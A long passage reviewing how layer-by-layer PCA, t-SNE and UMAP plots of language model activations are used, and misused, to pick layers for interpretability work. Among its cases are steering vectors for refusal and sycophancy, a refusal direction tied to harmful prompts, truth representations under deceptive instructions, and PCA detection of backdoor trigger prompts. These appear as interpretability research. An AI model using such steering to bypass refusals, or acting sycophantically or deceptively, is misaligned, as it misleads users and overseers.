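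Ning and colleagues found that the average length of the activations rose gradually through the layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, then jumped in the last block. When they plotted all the layers together, the late ones dominated the plot. They therefore divided each activation by its length before fitting the PCA, which keeps its direction and discards any information in its length. But the attention and MLP parts of these models also receive a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the normalized plot is probably closer to what those parts work with.

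The first token in a text is a more extreme case. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured six models and found that the length of its activation rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. They proved that one such vector is enough to dominate a PCA without centring. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others line up with it. Along the first token's own direction, the squares add up to M + αR. The leading axis has the largest sum of any direction, so its sum, σ₁², must satisfy

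σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

If the first token's activation in a 2,048-token text is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the leading axis accounts for at least 99.8% of the total variance. The other 2,047 tokens would look like a single dot in the plot.

In a given model, the first token's activation becomes much longer than the others at the same layer whatever the text, usually within the first few layers, and the lengths even out again near the end. A series of plots that includes the first token would therefore change abruptly at two depths for reasons unrelated to the concept under study, and these changes can be mistaken for a discovery about a layer. In Llama 3 8B, the jump in length comes mostly from a single MLP. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token, that token's activation stayed within twice the length of the others.

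Leaving the first token out loses little, because its activation is nearly the same for every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's direction hardly varies with the input after the jump. When Ning and colleagues fed every token in LLaMa's vocabulary to the model on its own, the vast majority produced very long activations, so the cause isn't just the special marker that many models place at the start of a text. They left the first token out of most of their plots. Plotting only the last token of each prompt also avoids the problem.

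### Depth, attention and position

Ning and colleagues recorded activations at six points in each block:

1. the rescaled input to attention
2. the output of attention
3. the residual stream after adding that output
4. the rescaled input to the MLP
5. the output of the MLP
6. the residual stream after adding that output

The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. GPT-2 received 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMa received the 64 longer passages described earlier.

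For most of the PCA plots, the team fitted the axes to all the activations but displayed only averages, because showing every point would have made the plots unreadable. Both kinds of average they used preserve differences between layers. Averaging over passages also preserves differences between token positions, while averaging over positions preserves differences between passages. Both hide some of the variation among individual activations. If passages vary independently, averaging 128 of them shrinks the variation between passages by a factor of about 11, so two layers can appear as separate groups even when their individual activations overlap heavily.

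In the resulting plots, both models show a clear progression from the early layers to the late ones. This is a useful check that the layers are in order, but it gives no reason to study one layer rather than another. Some progression is almost inevitable because each layer adds to the output of the one before. The plotting method also makes the progression more visible, because the pooled PCA used for the axes captures differences between layers as well as between inputs, and the averaging then removed much of the variation between inputs.

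More surprisingly, the outputs of attention and the MLPs, taken before the model adds them to the residual stream, occupied separate regions of the plot in the middle blocks (2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMa, counting from zero). This held with and without scaling to unit length. It also held in UMAP plots of individual activations, so averaging can't explain it. Ning and colleagues believe they were the first to document this separation. The plots don't show what the two kinds of output contain, but they suggest that a researcher looking for a concept should plot attention and MLP outputs separately, because otherwise the main groups may simply be the two types of component.

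Token position also produced a strong pattern. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and other researchers had found that these vectors form a helix. When Ning and colleagues averaged the residual stream over passages and middle layers, the helix was visible in all 15 pairs of the first six components. LLaMa instead encodes position inside attention. Its early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, and this pattern disappeared in the later components. The team could not tell whether the tail came from the position encoding or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows.

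Position can therefore be a nuisance feature. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, their last tokens sit at later positions, and the two classes may separate for that reason alone.

### How stable were the UMAP plots?

Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 random activations and plotted a different 500,000. They repeated this several times after a reviewer raised concerns about stability. The separation between attention and MLP outputs appeared every time, and GPT-2's plots were very consistent. In LLaMa's plots, a few distant outliers sometimes compressed the other points into a small area. Three of the six example runs had such outliers, and in one of them the main cluster was severely compressed.

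The team had set UMAP to compare only directions, so the vectors' lengths did not cause the outliers. The outlier vectors were also long enough for their directions to be meaningful. The team checked 15 of the 64 passages for one particular run and found outliers in two. In one, the only outlier among 90,068 activations was the MLP output in block 20 for the full stop after a recipe's title. The other had 137 outliers, all from attention in block 19 and nearly all for the same vertical-bar token.

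UMAP placed the full stop and the vertical bars almost on top of each other. But the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, so their directions were almost unrelated. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 activations gave worse results, with extreme outliers nearly every time. The team spent a day adjusting the settings but couldn't remove the outliers.

### Following words from layer to layer

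Interactive tools for comparing layers predate large language models. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used projections to study the relationships among a network's inputs and among its neurons. The Grand Tour slowly rotates high-dimensional data and animates its two-dimensional projection. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger adapted it for neural networks, using the network's own weights to align neighbouring layers. In a clothing classifier, they could trace the separation of shoes from other items back to layer 5. UMAP Tour added Procrustes alignment, which can align any two layers, including layers from different networks.

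*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for words in a language model. It places the plots for successive layers side by side and draws a line from each word's position in one plot to its position in the next. Words that move together form a thick band, and a word that changes group stands out. The user can choose PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, and can show two at once. The program shifts some groups vertically to keep the bands apart, so distances between groups in these plots are unreliable.

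The program also estimates how badly each plot misrepresents the original activations. It first finds clusters in the full vectors. For each point, it then takes as many nearest neighbours in the plot as there are other points in its cluster. The false negative rate is the share of those other cluster points missing from the neighbours, and the false positive rate is the share of all points outside the cluster that are among the neighbours. Suppose a plot has 150 points and one of them shares a cluster with 30 others. If 24 of its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot belong to that cluster, the false negative rate is 6/30, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 6/119, or about 5%.

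Sevastjanova and colleagues asked a computational linguist to use LayerFlow to examine several ambiguous words in BERT, an older language model. For "strike", PCA did poorly at the two middle layers examined, where lines connecting each word to its nearest neighbour in the full activations often ran between separate groups in the plot. Aligned UMAP gave three distinct groups, including one for hunger strikes, that largely matched the full activations.

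For "cell", the error scores were misleading. In the early layers, Aligned UMAP separated mobile phones from the other meanings and put biological, prison and political cells close together. The false positive rate was high, but the linguist could see that these three meanings were still distinct and concluded that the clustering step had wrongly merged them. PCA worked well for this word. Its first component separated phones from the rest, and its second component separated biological cells from prison cells at layers 2, 4 and 5. At layers 4 and 5, the phrase "cell block" formed a further group.

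A third word, "post", shows how this can affect the choice of a layer. At layers 1 to 4, the full activations were very similar, but Aligned UMAP magnified small differences into distinct groups. Many words were in a different group from their nearest neighbour. Someone who looked only at the plots could have concluded that BERT already distinguished the meanings of "post" at layer 1.

The case studies involved one linguist and no more than about 150 points per layer, so they don't establish which projection is generally better. They show that projection error can vary from layer to layer within one series of plots. A layer may therefore look more structured than adjacent layers because the projection distorted it more. Drawing each point's true nearest neighbours on every plot is an easy way to check for this.

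## What have layer-by-layer plots shown about where concepts appear?

Layer-by-layer plots of language models often show a concept's groups emerging before the middle of the network, sometimes within a single layer. In most of the well-known examples, however, the researchers chose which layer to study by another method, such as patching or a steering sweep, and used the plots to check their data or illustrate their findings.

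### Behaviours in Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues made steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each contrast pair used one multiple-choice question, ending in one prompt with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and in the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The team recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, and ran PCA on the activations.

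The activations always split by letter, A or B, and from about a third of the way through the layers they also split by behaviour. For refusal, the split by behaviour appeared abruptly, with no clear grouping at layer 9 and visible groups at layer 10. The other datasets showed the same trend.

The answer letter is a nuisance feature here. It cancels out of the mean difference if the behaviour matches A in half the questions and B in the other half, but in a PCA plot it can still take up one of the two axes, leaving only one for the behaviour.

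Panickssery's earlier post, *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, has similar plots for every layer of Llama 2 7B and its chat version, made with t-SNE on 500 points at a time. The letters separated from the first layer, and sycophantic answers formed groups around layers 10 to 15. The groups were clearer in the chat model, which Panickssery took as evidence that sycophancy is a stronger component in that model. This is weak evidence, because clean t-SNE groups are a poor guide to how far apart the classes are.

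In both cases, the researchers used the plots to judge datasets. The post advises researchers to check that a dataset's activations group by the property of interest before making a steering vector from it. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by steering at each one in turn, adding and subtracting the vector and measuring the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

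For refusal, the groups appeared three layers before the best layer for steering. Starting at layer 10 might have worked nearly as well, since the vector from layer 13 also worked when the team added it at other layers, and its effect was even larger at some earlier ones. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, and the team suggests that the model may already have used the information by then. The exact best layer is uncertain because the sweep used the same multiplier at every layer, and the team acknowledges that different layers could need different strengths. Newer studies also find that reading and steering can favour different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) puts the best layers for reading and steering at 27 and 20 in one model, while *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports almost no steering effect at a probe's best layer in another.

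### Is the jump at layer 10 real?

The refusal plots have two possible explanations. The model may add most of the information at layer 10, perhaps because an attention head copies it to the answer letter from earlier in the prompt. Alternatively, the behaviour may grow steadily and overtake a nuisance feature at layer 10, like the concept in the earlier invented example. Two-dimensional plots of layers 9 and 10 look much the same either way.

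*Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an informal write-up of a related experiment, offers some evidence of a real change nearby. It compares the mean differences for several behaviours across layers. From around layer 11, these mean differences vary more smoothly from one layer to the next in both the base and chat models. It uses cosine similarity in the full activation space, so the order of the components cannot affect the comparisons.

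But steady growth could produce this pattern too. While a behaviour is weak, its mean difference is largely sampling noise and leftover differences between the prompts. The direction would settle once the behaviour outweighed them, even if no single layer contributed much. Training probes at layers 9 and 10 would be a better test. Accuracy should jump between the two layers if the information arrives at layer 10, and barely change if two components merely swapped places. Plotting the third and fourth components at layer 9 would also help, because any groups there would show that the model already separated the classes.

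### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to plot. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled as true or false, followed by a third for the model to judge. The third statement placed Chicago in Canada in the false version and Toronto in Canada in the true version. They patched the residual stream from the true version into the false one, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE".

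Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the second group represented whether the statement was true, so they ran PCA on the activations at the full stop in layer 15, the latest layer in that group.

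The true and false statements separated clearly in the first two components. The datasets made this easier because each used a single template and topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The plots alone could not have singled out layer 15, since the results looked similar at any layer from the early-middle to the late-middle of the network.

The choice of token made more difference. When Marks and Tegmark used the statement's last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Someone who plotted only that token might have rejected a layer where truth was clearly visible one token later. The full stop is not always the right token either, since patching in the 70-billion-parameter model showed that it carried information about the whole statement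 for cities but not for Spanish translations.

#### Why conjunctions separated later

Marks and Tegmark also plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations at several depths. The early layers showed no useful structure, but true and false statements rapidly separated into groups in the early-middle layers. This separation emerged later for conjunctions, which had the form "It is the case both that … and that …".

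The paper's explanation is that the model builds up from surface features to more abstract ones, and a conjunction takes more steps. This is plausible because the model has to evaluate two claims and combine the results. However, each conjunction also names two cities and two countries, and this extra variation could keep truth from appearing on the first two axes until later layers, even if the model already represents it earlier.

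#### Statements and their negations

A second series of plots combined the city statements with their negations, such as "The city of [city] is not in [country]". In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so true plain statements were on the same side as false negated ones. At layer 12 the two axes of separation were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

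Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association. For example, Paris and France are closely associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. They suggest that later layers represent truth itself more strongly.

A simple model shows how this could produce the rotation. Suppose truth has strength T along one direction, u, and association has strength A along a perpendicular direction, v. The mean differences between true and false statements are then proportional to

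- Tu + Av for plain statements
- Tu − Av for negated statements.

The cosine of the angle between them is

(T² − A²) / (T² + A²).

If truth is half as strong as association, the cosine is −0.6 and the angle is 127 degrees. If they are equally strong, the angle is 90 degrees, and if truth is twice as strong, it is 53 degrees. Steady growth in the strength of truth is therefore enough to turn the axes from opposite to aligned. The right angle at layer 12 does not necessarily mean that the model represents truth separately for plain and negated statements.

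Plotting only the plain statements can therefore mislead the choice of layer, because true and false statements can separate before the model represents truth strongly. Text probability poses a similar problem, since the log probability that the 70B model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain city statements but at −0.63 for negated ones. A researcher looking for a truth representation should plot both kinds of statement together and prefer layers where true and false separate in the same direction for both.

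Concepts can also become easier to tell apart in later layers. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement are entangled in early layers but have distinct directions in later ones. An early layer might therefore show that a model is agreeing with the user, but not whether the agreement is sycophantic or genuine.

#### Testing whether the model uses these activations

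Marks and Tegmark followed up the plots with a causal experiment. They computed a truth direction from one dataset, then added it to the activations at the end of false statements or subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse for true statements.

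The mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false on Spanish translations in LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the negated city statements to the data raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.97. The direction from a logistic regression probe trained on the plain city statements scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two methods classified the translations with about equal accuracy. The experiment shows that later layers use information in these activations, and that the choice of direction can greatly change the effect even at a well-chosen location.

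### The same questions in five languages

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) focused on layers where groups disappear, rather than layers where they appear, as in the earlier examples. They used GPT-4 to translate three sets of logic problems and one set of school maths problems from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. They then plotted the last-token activations at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and all 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

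The PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots all showed the activations grouped by language near the input and output, and mixed in the middle. In a PCA plot alone, mixing could mean that the first two components no longer captured language. The t-SNE and UMAP plots make this less likely because near neighbours were also mixed in them. A probe might still identify the language in those layers.

Shao and colleagues propose that the model first turns the text into abstract concepts, then reasons with them, and finally turns the result back into text. They divide the reasoning stage into active layers and "idle" ones that change the activations very little.

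The plots agree with this account, but they did not determine the boundaries. Those came from two measurements in the full activation space. The first was the average cosine similarity, g(k), between versions of the same question in two languages at layer k. In both models it rose early on, stayed fairly high through the middle layers and fell near the end. The similarity between different questions in the same language did the opposite. The team placed the first boundary where the second difference,

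g(k+1) − 2g(k) + g(k−1),

first changes sign, which is where the initial rise begins to level off. For one set of logic problems in English and Chinese, Llama's similarities at layers 0 to 3 were 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The second difference is +0.047 at layer 1 and −0.078 at layer 2, so the boundary is at layer 2. For Qwen the boundary was at layer 3.

The second measurement was the similarity between each layer and the next. The team counted a run of layers as idle if this similarity was above 0.94, and the final stage began where it fell below 0.94 again. By this measure, for the same problems in Llama, layers 2 to 19 were active, layers 20 to 29 were idle, and only layers 30 and 31 turned the answer back into text.

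The last boundary fits the language data poorly. The similarity between the English and Chinese versions had already fallen from 0.813 at layer 23 to 0.629 at layer 29, in layers that the method labels idle. Small changes to each activation can add up to a large change over several layers. The first boundary is also somewhat arbitrary, since the similarity continued to rise until layer 12, where it reached 0.851.

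Shao and colleagues used the stages to decide which layers to train further. They reduced the numerical precision of one stage at a time to see how much accuracy fell, then did the reverse, and trained only the stage that seemed most important. On average this took 11.4% less time than training all the layers. For the logic problems, the active reasoning layers ranked as the most important in both models. For school maths, however, Llama did best when they trained only its first two layers, where the plots still grouped the activations by language. Its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 67.9% when they trained its active reasoning layers and 67.8% when they trained all the layers.

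### One number per layer

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) compared layers in a single chart, with depth along the horizontal axis, instead of using a scatter plot for every layer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions and recorded the last token's activation just before each attention and MLP block, after the model had rescaled it. At each of these points, they projected the activations onto the mean difference, δ, scaled to length 1.

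In the chart, the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts lay on opposite sides of zero. The gap between them widened gradually with depth, levelled off and then widened sharply near the final layer. The chart avoids the problem of flipped or swapped axes because the harmful class always has the higher average along δ. But because δ is different at each point, the chart does not show whether the concept keeps the same direction.

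It also leaves out the spread within each class. If the same prompts supply both the direction and the averages, the gap between the two lines is

(μ₁ − μ₀) · δ / |δ| = |δ|,

which is just the length of the mean difference. The gap can double while the classes overlap as much as before, if the spread along that direction doubles too. Nor is it ever likely to be zero. With groups of these sizes, random labels would typically produce a gap of about 7% of the activations' root-mean-square distance from their average. Adding a band for the spread, and using separate prompts for the direction and the chart, would fix both problems.

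Vu and Nguyen relied only a little on the chart to choose a layer. They suspected that the late rise reflected a filtering step just before the model produced a token, so they excluded that point. They then chose the remaining direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the directions at other layers, and used it to steer at every layer.

### Plots that guided the search

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used layer-wise patterns to decide where to look for how a model can report a change to its own activations. Each prompt listed ten tokens. The researchers either added a concept vector to the activation at one of these tokens or changed nothing, and the model had to name the affected position or answer "none".

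They examined the activations at the end of the prompt in two ways. First, they computed the difference in mean activations between trials where the model named a position and trials where it answered "none". They then projected other trials, with different concepts and different listed tokens, onto this direction and plotted the full distribution at each layer. This avoids both weaknesses of the averages in the previous chart. Trials with the two kinds of answer began to separate in the middle layers.

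For the second, they used K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters by distance, and checked whether the clusters matched the ten positions. In all three models, accuracy rose sharply from one layer to the next. PCA plots showed the same change. The positions largely overlapped in one layer and formed distinct clusters in the next.

These results suggested that the middle layers determine whether the model reports a change and that slightly later layers select the position. The team searched the middle layers for attention heads that affect whether the model reports a change. They patched individual heads across the layers to find those that select the position.

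| Model | Layers in the model | Layers searched for heads that affect whether the model reports a change | Layer where positions form clusters | Layer of the main position-selecting heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 17–23 | 24 | 24 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 13–16 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 21–28 | 29 | 29 |

In the patching experiments, most heads had almost no effect on whether the model named the correct position, and the one or two with the largest effect were in the layer where the clusters appeared. When Zou and colleagues redirected these heads' attention to a different position, that position became the model's most frequent answer on average, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

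The team also checked whether the plots had made the search for the other heads too narrow. They repeated the search in Gemma over layers 12 to 27. Layers 12 to 20 contained 56% of the candidate heads, so a random choice of 32 would include about 18 from those layers. The search chose only five heads from those layers for turning reports on and two for turning reports off. The rest were in layers 21 to 27, within the range the plots had suggested.

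The sudden appearance also had a real cause in this case. K-means uses the full activations, so a swap in the order of the components could not explain the jump, although K-means is more sensitive to large differences and could miss a weak one. The patching results are stronger evidence, because they identify heads in that layer that carry the position information. This information was available from layer 0 or 3, where the researchers added the vector, but the heads brought it to the end of the prompt only many layers later. The clusters therefore marked the layer where the information reached the plotted token. The refusal groups at layer 10 of Llama 2 might have a similar cause, since the answer letter also has to receive information from earlier in the prompt, but only patching could confirm that.

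The experiment's conditions were unusually favourable for producing clear plots. The added vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they changed, and the team kept the 300 concepts whose positions the models had reported most accurately in earlier tests. A concept that arises naturally from the text is likely to leave a weaker signal, and its groups may be less distinct in the layer that contains the relevant heads.

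## When does a plot hide real structure or show structure that does not matter?

A layer's plot can fail to show a concept in the text that the layer represents well, because that concept is only one of many things that vary between inputs. The groups that do appear may come from the wording of the prompts, the plotting method, or structure present before training.

### How an easy feature hides a hard one

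Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on tasks where they knew exactly what each network had to compute. In the simplest task, the network took 32 binary inputs and gave two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network got both answers right on every test example.

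The team then looked at the last layer before the output. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, and measured the share of variance it explained on held-out inputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, a follow-up on the implications for neuroscience, that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%.

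In a PCA plot, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made almost no difference. With only the first two components, the network still got the easy answer right every time but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard one. t-SNE plots showed the hard feature somewhat more clearly, but it became difficult to find there too once the network had to compute enough easy features.

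PCA leaves out the hard feature because it has low variance, and methods that compare distances have a similar bias. If a feature puts its two classes at +a and −a along one direction, its variance is a², and it adds 4a² to the squared distance between any two inputs that differ in it. A feature with ten times the variance therefore contributes ten times as much to squared distances. This affects t-SNE, UMAP and K-means. It also affects representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are far apart in both. By that measure, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one.

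Comparisons between neighbouring layers can miss a hard feature for the same reason. Suppose a layer adds a new feature at right angles to the existing activation, and the feature's squared length is 5% of the activation's. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after the layer is then 1/√1.05, or 0.976. Shao and colleagues counted layers as idle when this similarity was above 0.94, so their method could label this layer idle even if the new feature is important.

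SAEs may share the bias, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. A simplified case shows how. Suppose a feature has strength a along its own direction, the SAE gives it the value z, and training minimises

(a − z)² + λz,

where λ sets the penalty for using features. The best choice is z = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The SAE drops any feature weaker than λ/2, however much the model depends on it. This is only a theoretical concern so far, since the team did not train SAEs on these networks.

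Most of the gap between the features seems to have two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be computed in more ways, so its variance is spread over more directions. Frequency also matters, since features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that answered questions about sentences, which noun appeared explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there were many possible nouns. A rare yes-or-no property will therefore probably have low variance among prompts on many topics.

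The bias can also favour features that are harder to learn. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The small networks slightly favoured the hard feature with one common training set-up. This makes it difficult to predict which features a plot will leave out, especially in a large language model, where nobody has a full list of the features.

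### When truth disappears from the plot

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. They asked the model to label statements as true or false under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, and recorded the residual stream at the last token before its answer.

In PCA plots of simple statements about cities, true and false statements began to separate around layer 8, were almost linearly separable by layer 14, and stayed apart through layer 32 with all three instructions. Probes trained on six simple topics were also most accurate near layer 14, so a researcher using the plots would have chosen about the right layer for reading the answer.

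The team then tried CommonClaim and CounterFact, two datasets that cover many topics in more varied wording. True and false statements overlapped in the PCA plots at every layer. Long and colleagues explain that when sentences are more varied, differences in vocabulary and sentence structure dominate the leading components. Probes trained only on the simple statements and their negations could still partly predict the model's answers on unseen datasets, including these two. Across all the unseen datasets, the probes worked best around layer 16.

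That is probably most of the explanation, but the model's own mistakes may also contribute. Under the neutral instruction, it judged 97% of the simple affirmative statements correctly, compared with 76% for CommonClaim and 75% for CounterFact. If the model misjudges a quarter of the statements, even a plot that perfectly separated its verdicts would mix the colours for true and false statements. The probes avoid this problem because they predict the model's answer rather than the truth, but for the same reason they don't show that the model can distinguish true statements from false ones.

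Long and colleagues also report that SAE features reveal structure that PCA misses. On CommonClaim, the average SAE features under honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. But this result compares two instructions, while the PCA plots compared true and false statements within each instruction. A deceptive instruction changes the prompt for every statement, so it likely has a larger and more consistent effect than whether a statement is true. The experiment shows that SAE features can be used to detect the instruction on varied text, but not that they separate true from false statements where PCA fails.

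The probe results show that a PCA plot with no visible structure is only weak evidence that a layer lacks the information. A failed linear probe is stronger evidence but not proof, since the information may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

### Too few examples, or one too many

A plot can also hide structure because the sample contains too few examples of it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used PCA to look for prompts containing a trigger in a fine-tuned model. The plot separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only 10. The model was the same, but with fewer triggered prompts, the trigger contributed much less to the total variance.

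t-SNE can miss clusters for other reasons. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives several examples of datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE plots failed to show. It also argues that the proofs that t-SNE recovers clusters rely on assumptions that real data often violate.

A single extra point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters correctly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. If points vary independently with variance s² in each of d dimensions, the squared distance between two of them is typically 2ds², but the squared distance from each to the average is only ds². The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE pulls them all towards it. PCA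 barely changed, because a point at the average adds no variance in any direction.

A researcher could accidentally cause this by adding the average activation to the data as a landmark before running t-SNE. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, although several could still change the shape of its clusters. The damage was more gradual with real text. Bergam and colleagues tested language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, and had to add 220 carefully placed points to halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

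### Groups that come from the prompts

Groups that appear in a plot may reflect something other than the concept. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They turned each review into a contrast pair by adding a sentence that called it positive in one prompt and negative in the other. They normalised the activations for the positive and negative prompts separately, to remove the average effect of those two words, and then subtracted one activation in each pair from the other.

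Originally, the first principal component of these differences separated positive reviews from negative ones. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompt pairs and "Shed" to the rest. The first component now separated the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs, and identified sentiment no better than chance. Both groupings were visible in the three-dimensional plot, but the sentiment grouping was less prominent.

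A more realistic version of the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The main clusters matched Alice's opinion, and the review's sentiment appeared only as subgroups within them. A researcher who did not know about Alice could have mistaken the two clear clusters for the model's own judgement.

The random word's effect surprisingly survived the subtraction, even though both prompts in a pair ended with the same word. If "Banana" had added the same vector to both activations, the subtraction would have removed nearly all of it. The word must have changed how the model represented the difference between "positive" and "negative". Contrast pairs therefore don't remove every nuisance feature that their two prompts share.

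*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the method of using the first component, on the grounds that a direction that clusters examples well should have high variance. But many directions can have high variance, and the one with the most may cluster the examples by something irrelevant. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising them within each cluster. In the banana experiment, this made the first component match the intended label again. However, if the clusters match the concept under study, the normalisation would remove that concept.

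Accidental differences in answer letter, last word, length or token position can have the same effect as the random words.

### Groups that come from the method

t-SNE and UMAP can turn tiny differences into clear shapes. Bergam and colleagues began with 200 points that were all exactly the same distance from each other, so there were no clusters at all. They then changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. By choosing the changes carefully, they could make t-SNE produce strikingly different plots, and UMAP was also very unstable on the same data. They proved that every layout t-SNE can settle on is also a possible layout for some dataset whose distances are this close to equal.

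Activations are high-dimensional, and distances between high-dimensional points are often nearly equal. Small differences between those distances can still reflect real classes. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the number of dimensions grew, but t-SNE still showed the two clusters correctly. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's output, which may help it ignore high-dimensional noise. When distances are nearly uniform, a clear pattern in a t-SNE plot could therefore be real or accidental, and readers can't tell which from the plot alone.

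PCA can produce components that look like waves from data that does not oscillate, as several studies cited in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) found. A wave or spiral in a plot of token positions therefore does not by itself show that the model uses one. The paper tests its own components by checking whether the model still performs well when its predictions rely on only some of them.

When there are few examples, even the plain mean difference can create groups from nothing. Suppose n activations vary independently in d dimensions, with the same standard deviation in each, and a researcher divides them at random into two equal classes. The class averages will differ slightly by chance in every dimension. Projected onto this mean difference, the same activations form two groups whose centres are about

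2√(d/n)

standard deviations apart. With 1,400 activations of 4,096 numbers, the gap is 3.4 standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between the groups classifies 96% of the activations "correctly", even though the labels mean nothing. New activations would show no gap on average.

In a real model, most of the variance lies in far fewer directions, so the effect is smaller. If the activations varied equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in the others, d would be 100 and the gap would fall to 0.5. But with 50 examples instead of 1,400, the gap would rise to 2.8.

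### Groups that exist before training

Similar inputs often produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The feature was one of the inputs, and enough of it remained after the random layers for the classifier to read it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how this can mislead language model researchers. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each SAE feature. To test the explanations, the team had a language model use them to judge whether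 the right tokens were marked in a text.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest models. The team also gave a trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, which reduced the scores to near chance. This suggests that many explanations succeed because a token starts with the same vector each time, which doesn't require any training.

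The trained and random networks did differ on another measure, the range of tokens each feature responded to. In later layers, features responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained networks but remained tied to one or a few in the random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

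Comparing a trained network with a copy that has random weights, as has been done for SAE scores, is also useful for scatter plots. If true statements contain different words from false ones, the random copy may separate them too. Groups that appear equally clearly in the random copy come from the wording of the prompts or the network's design.

### Patterns that fail on new inputs

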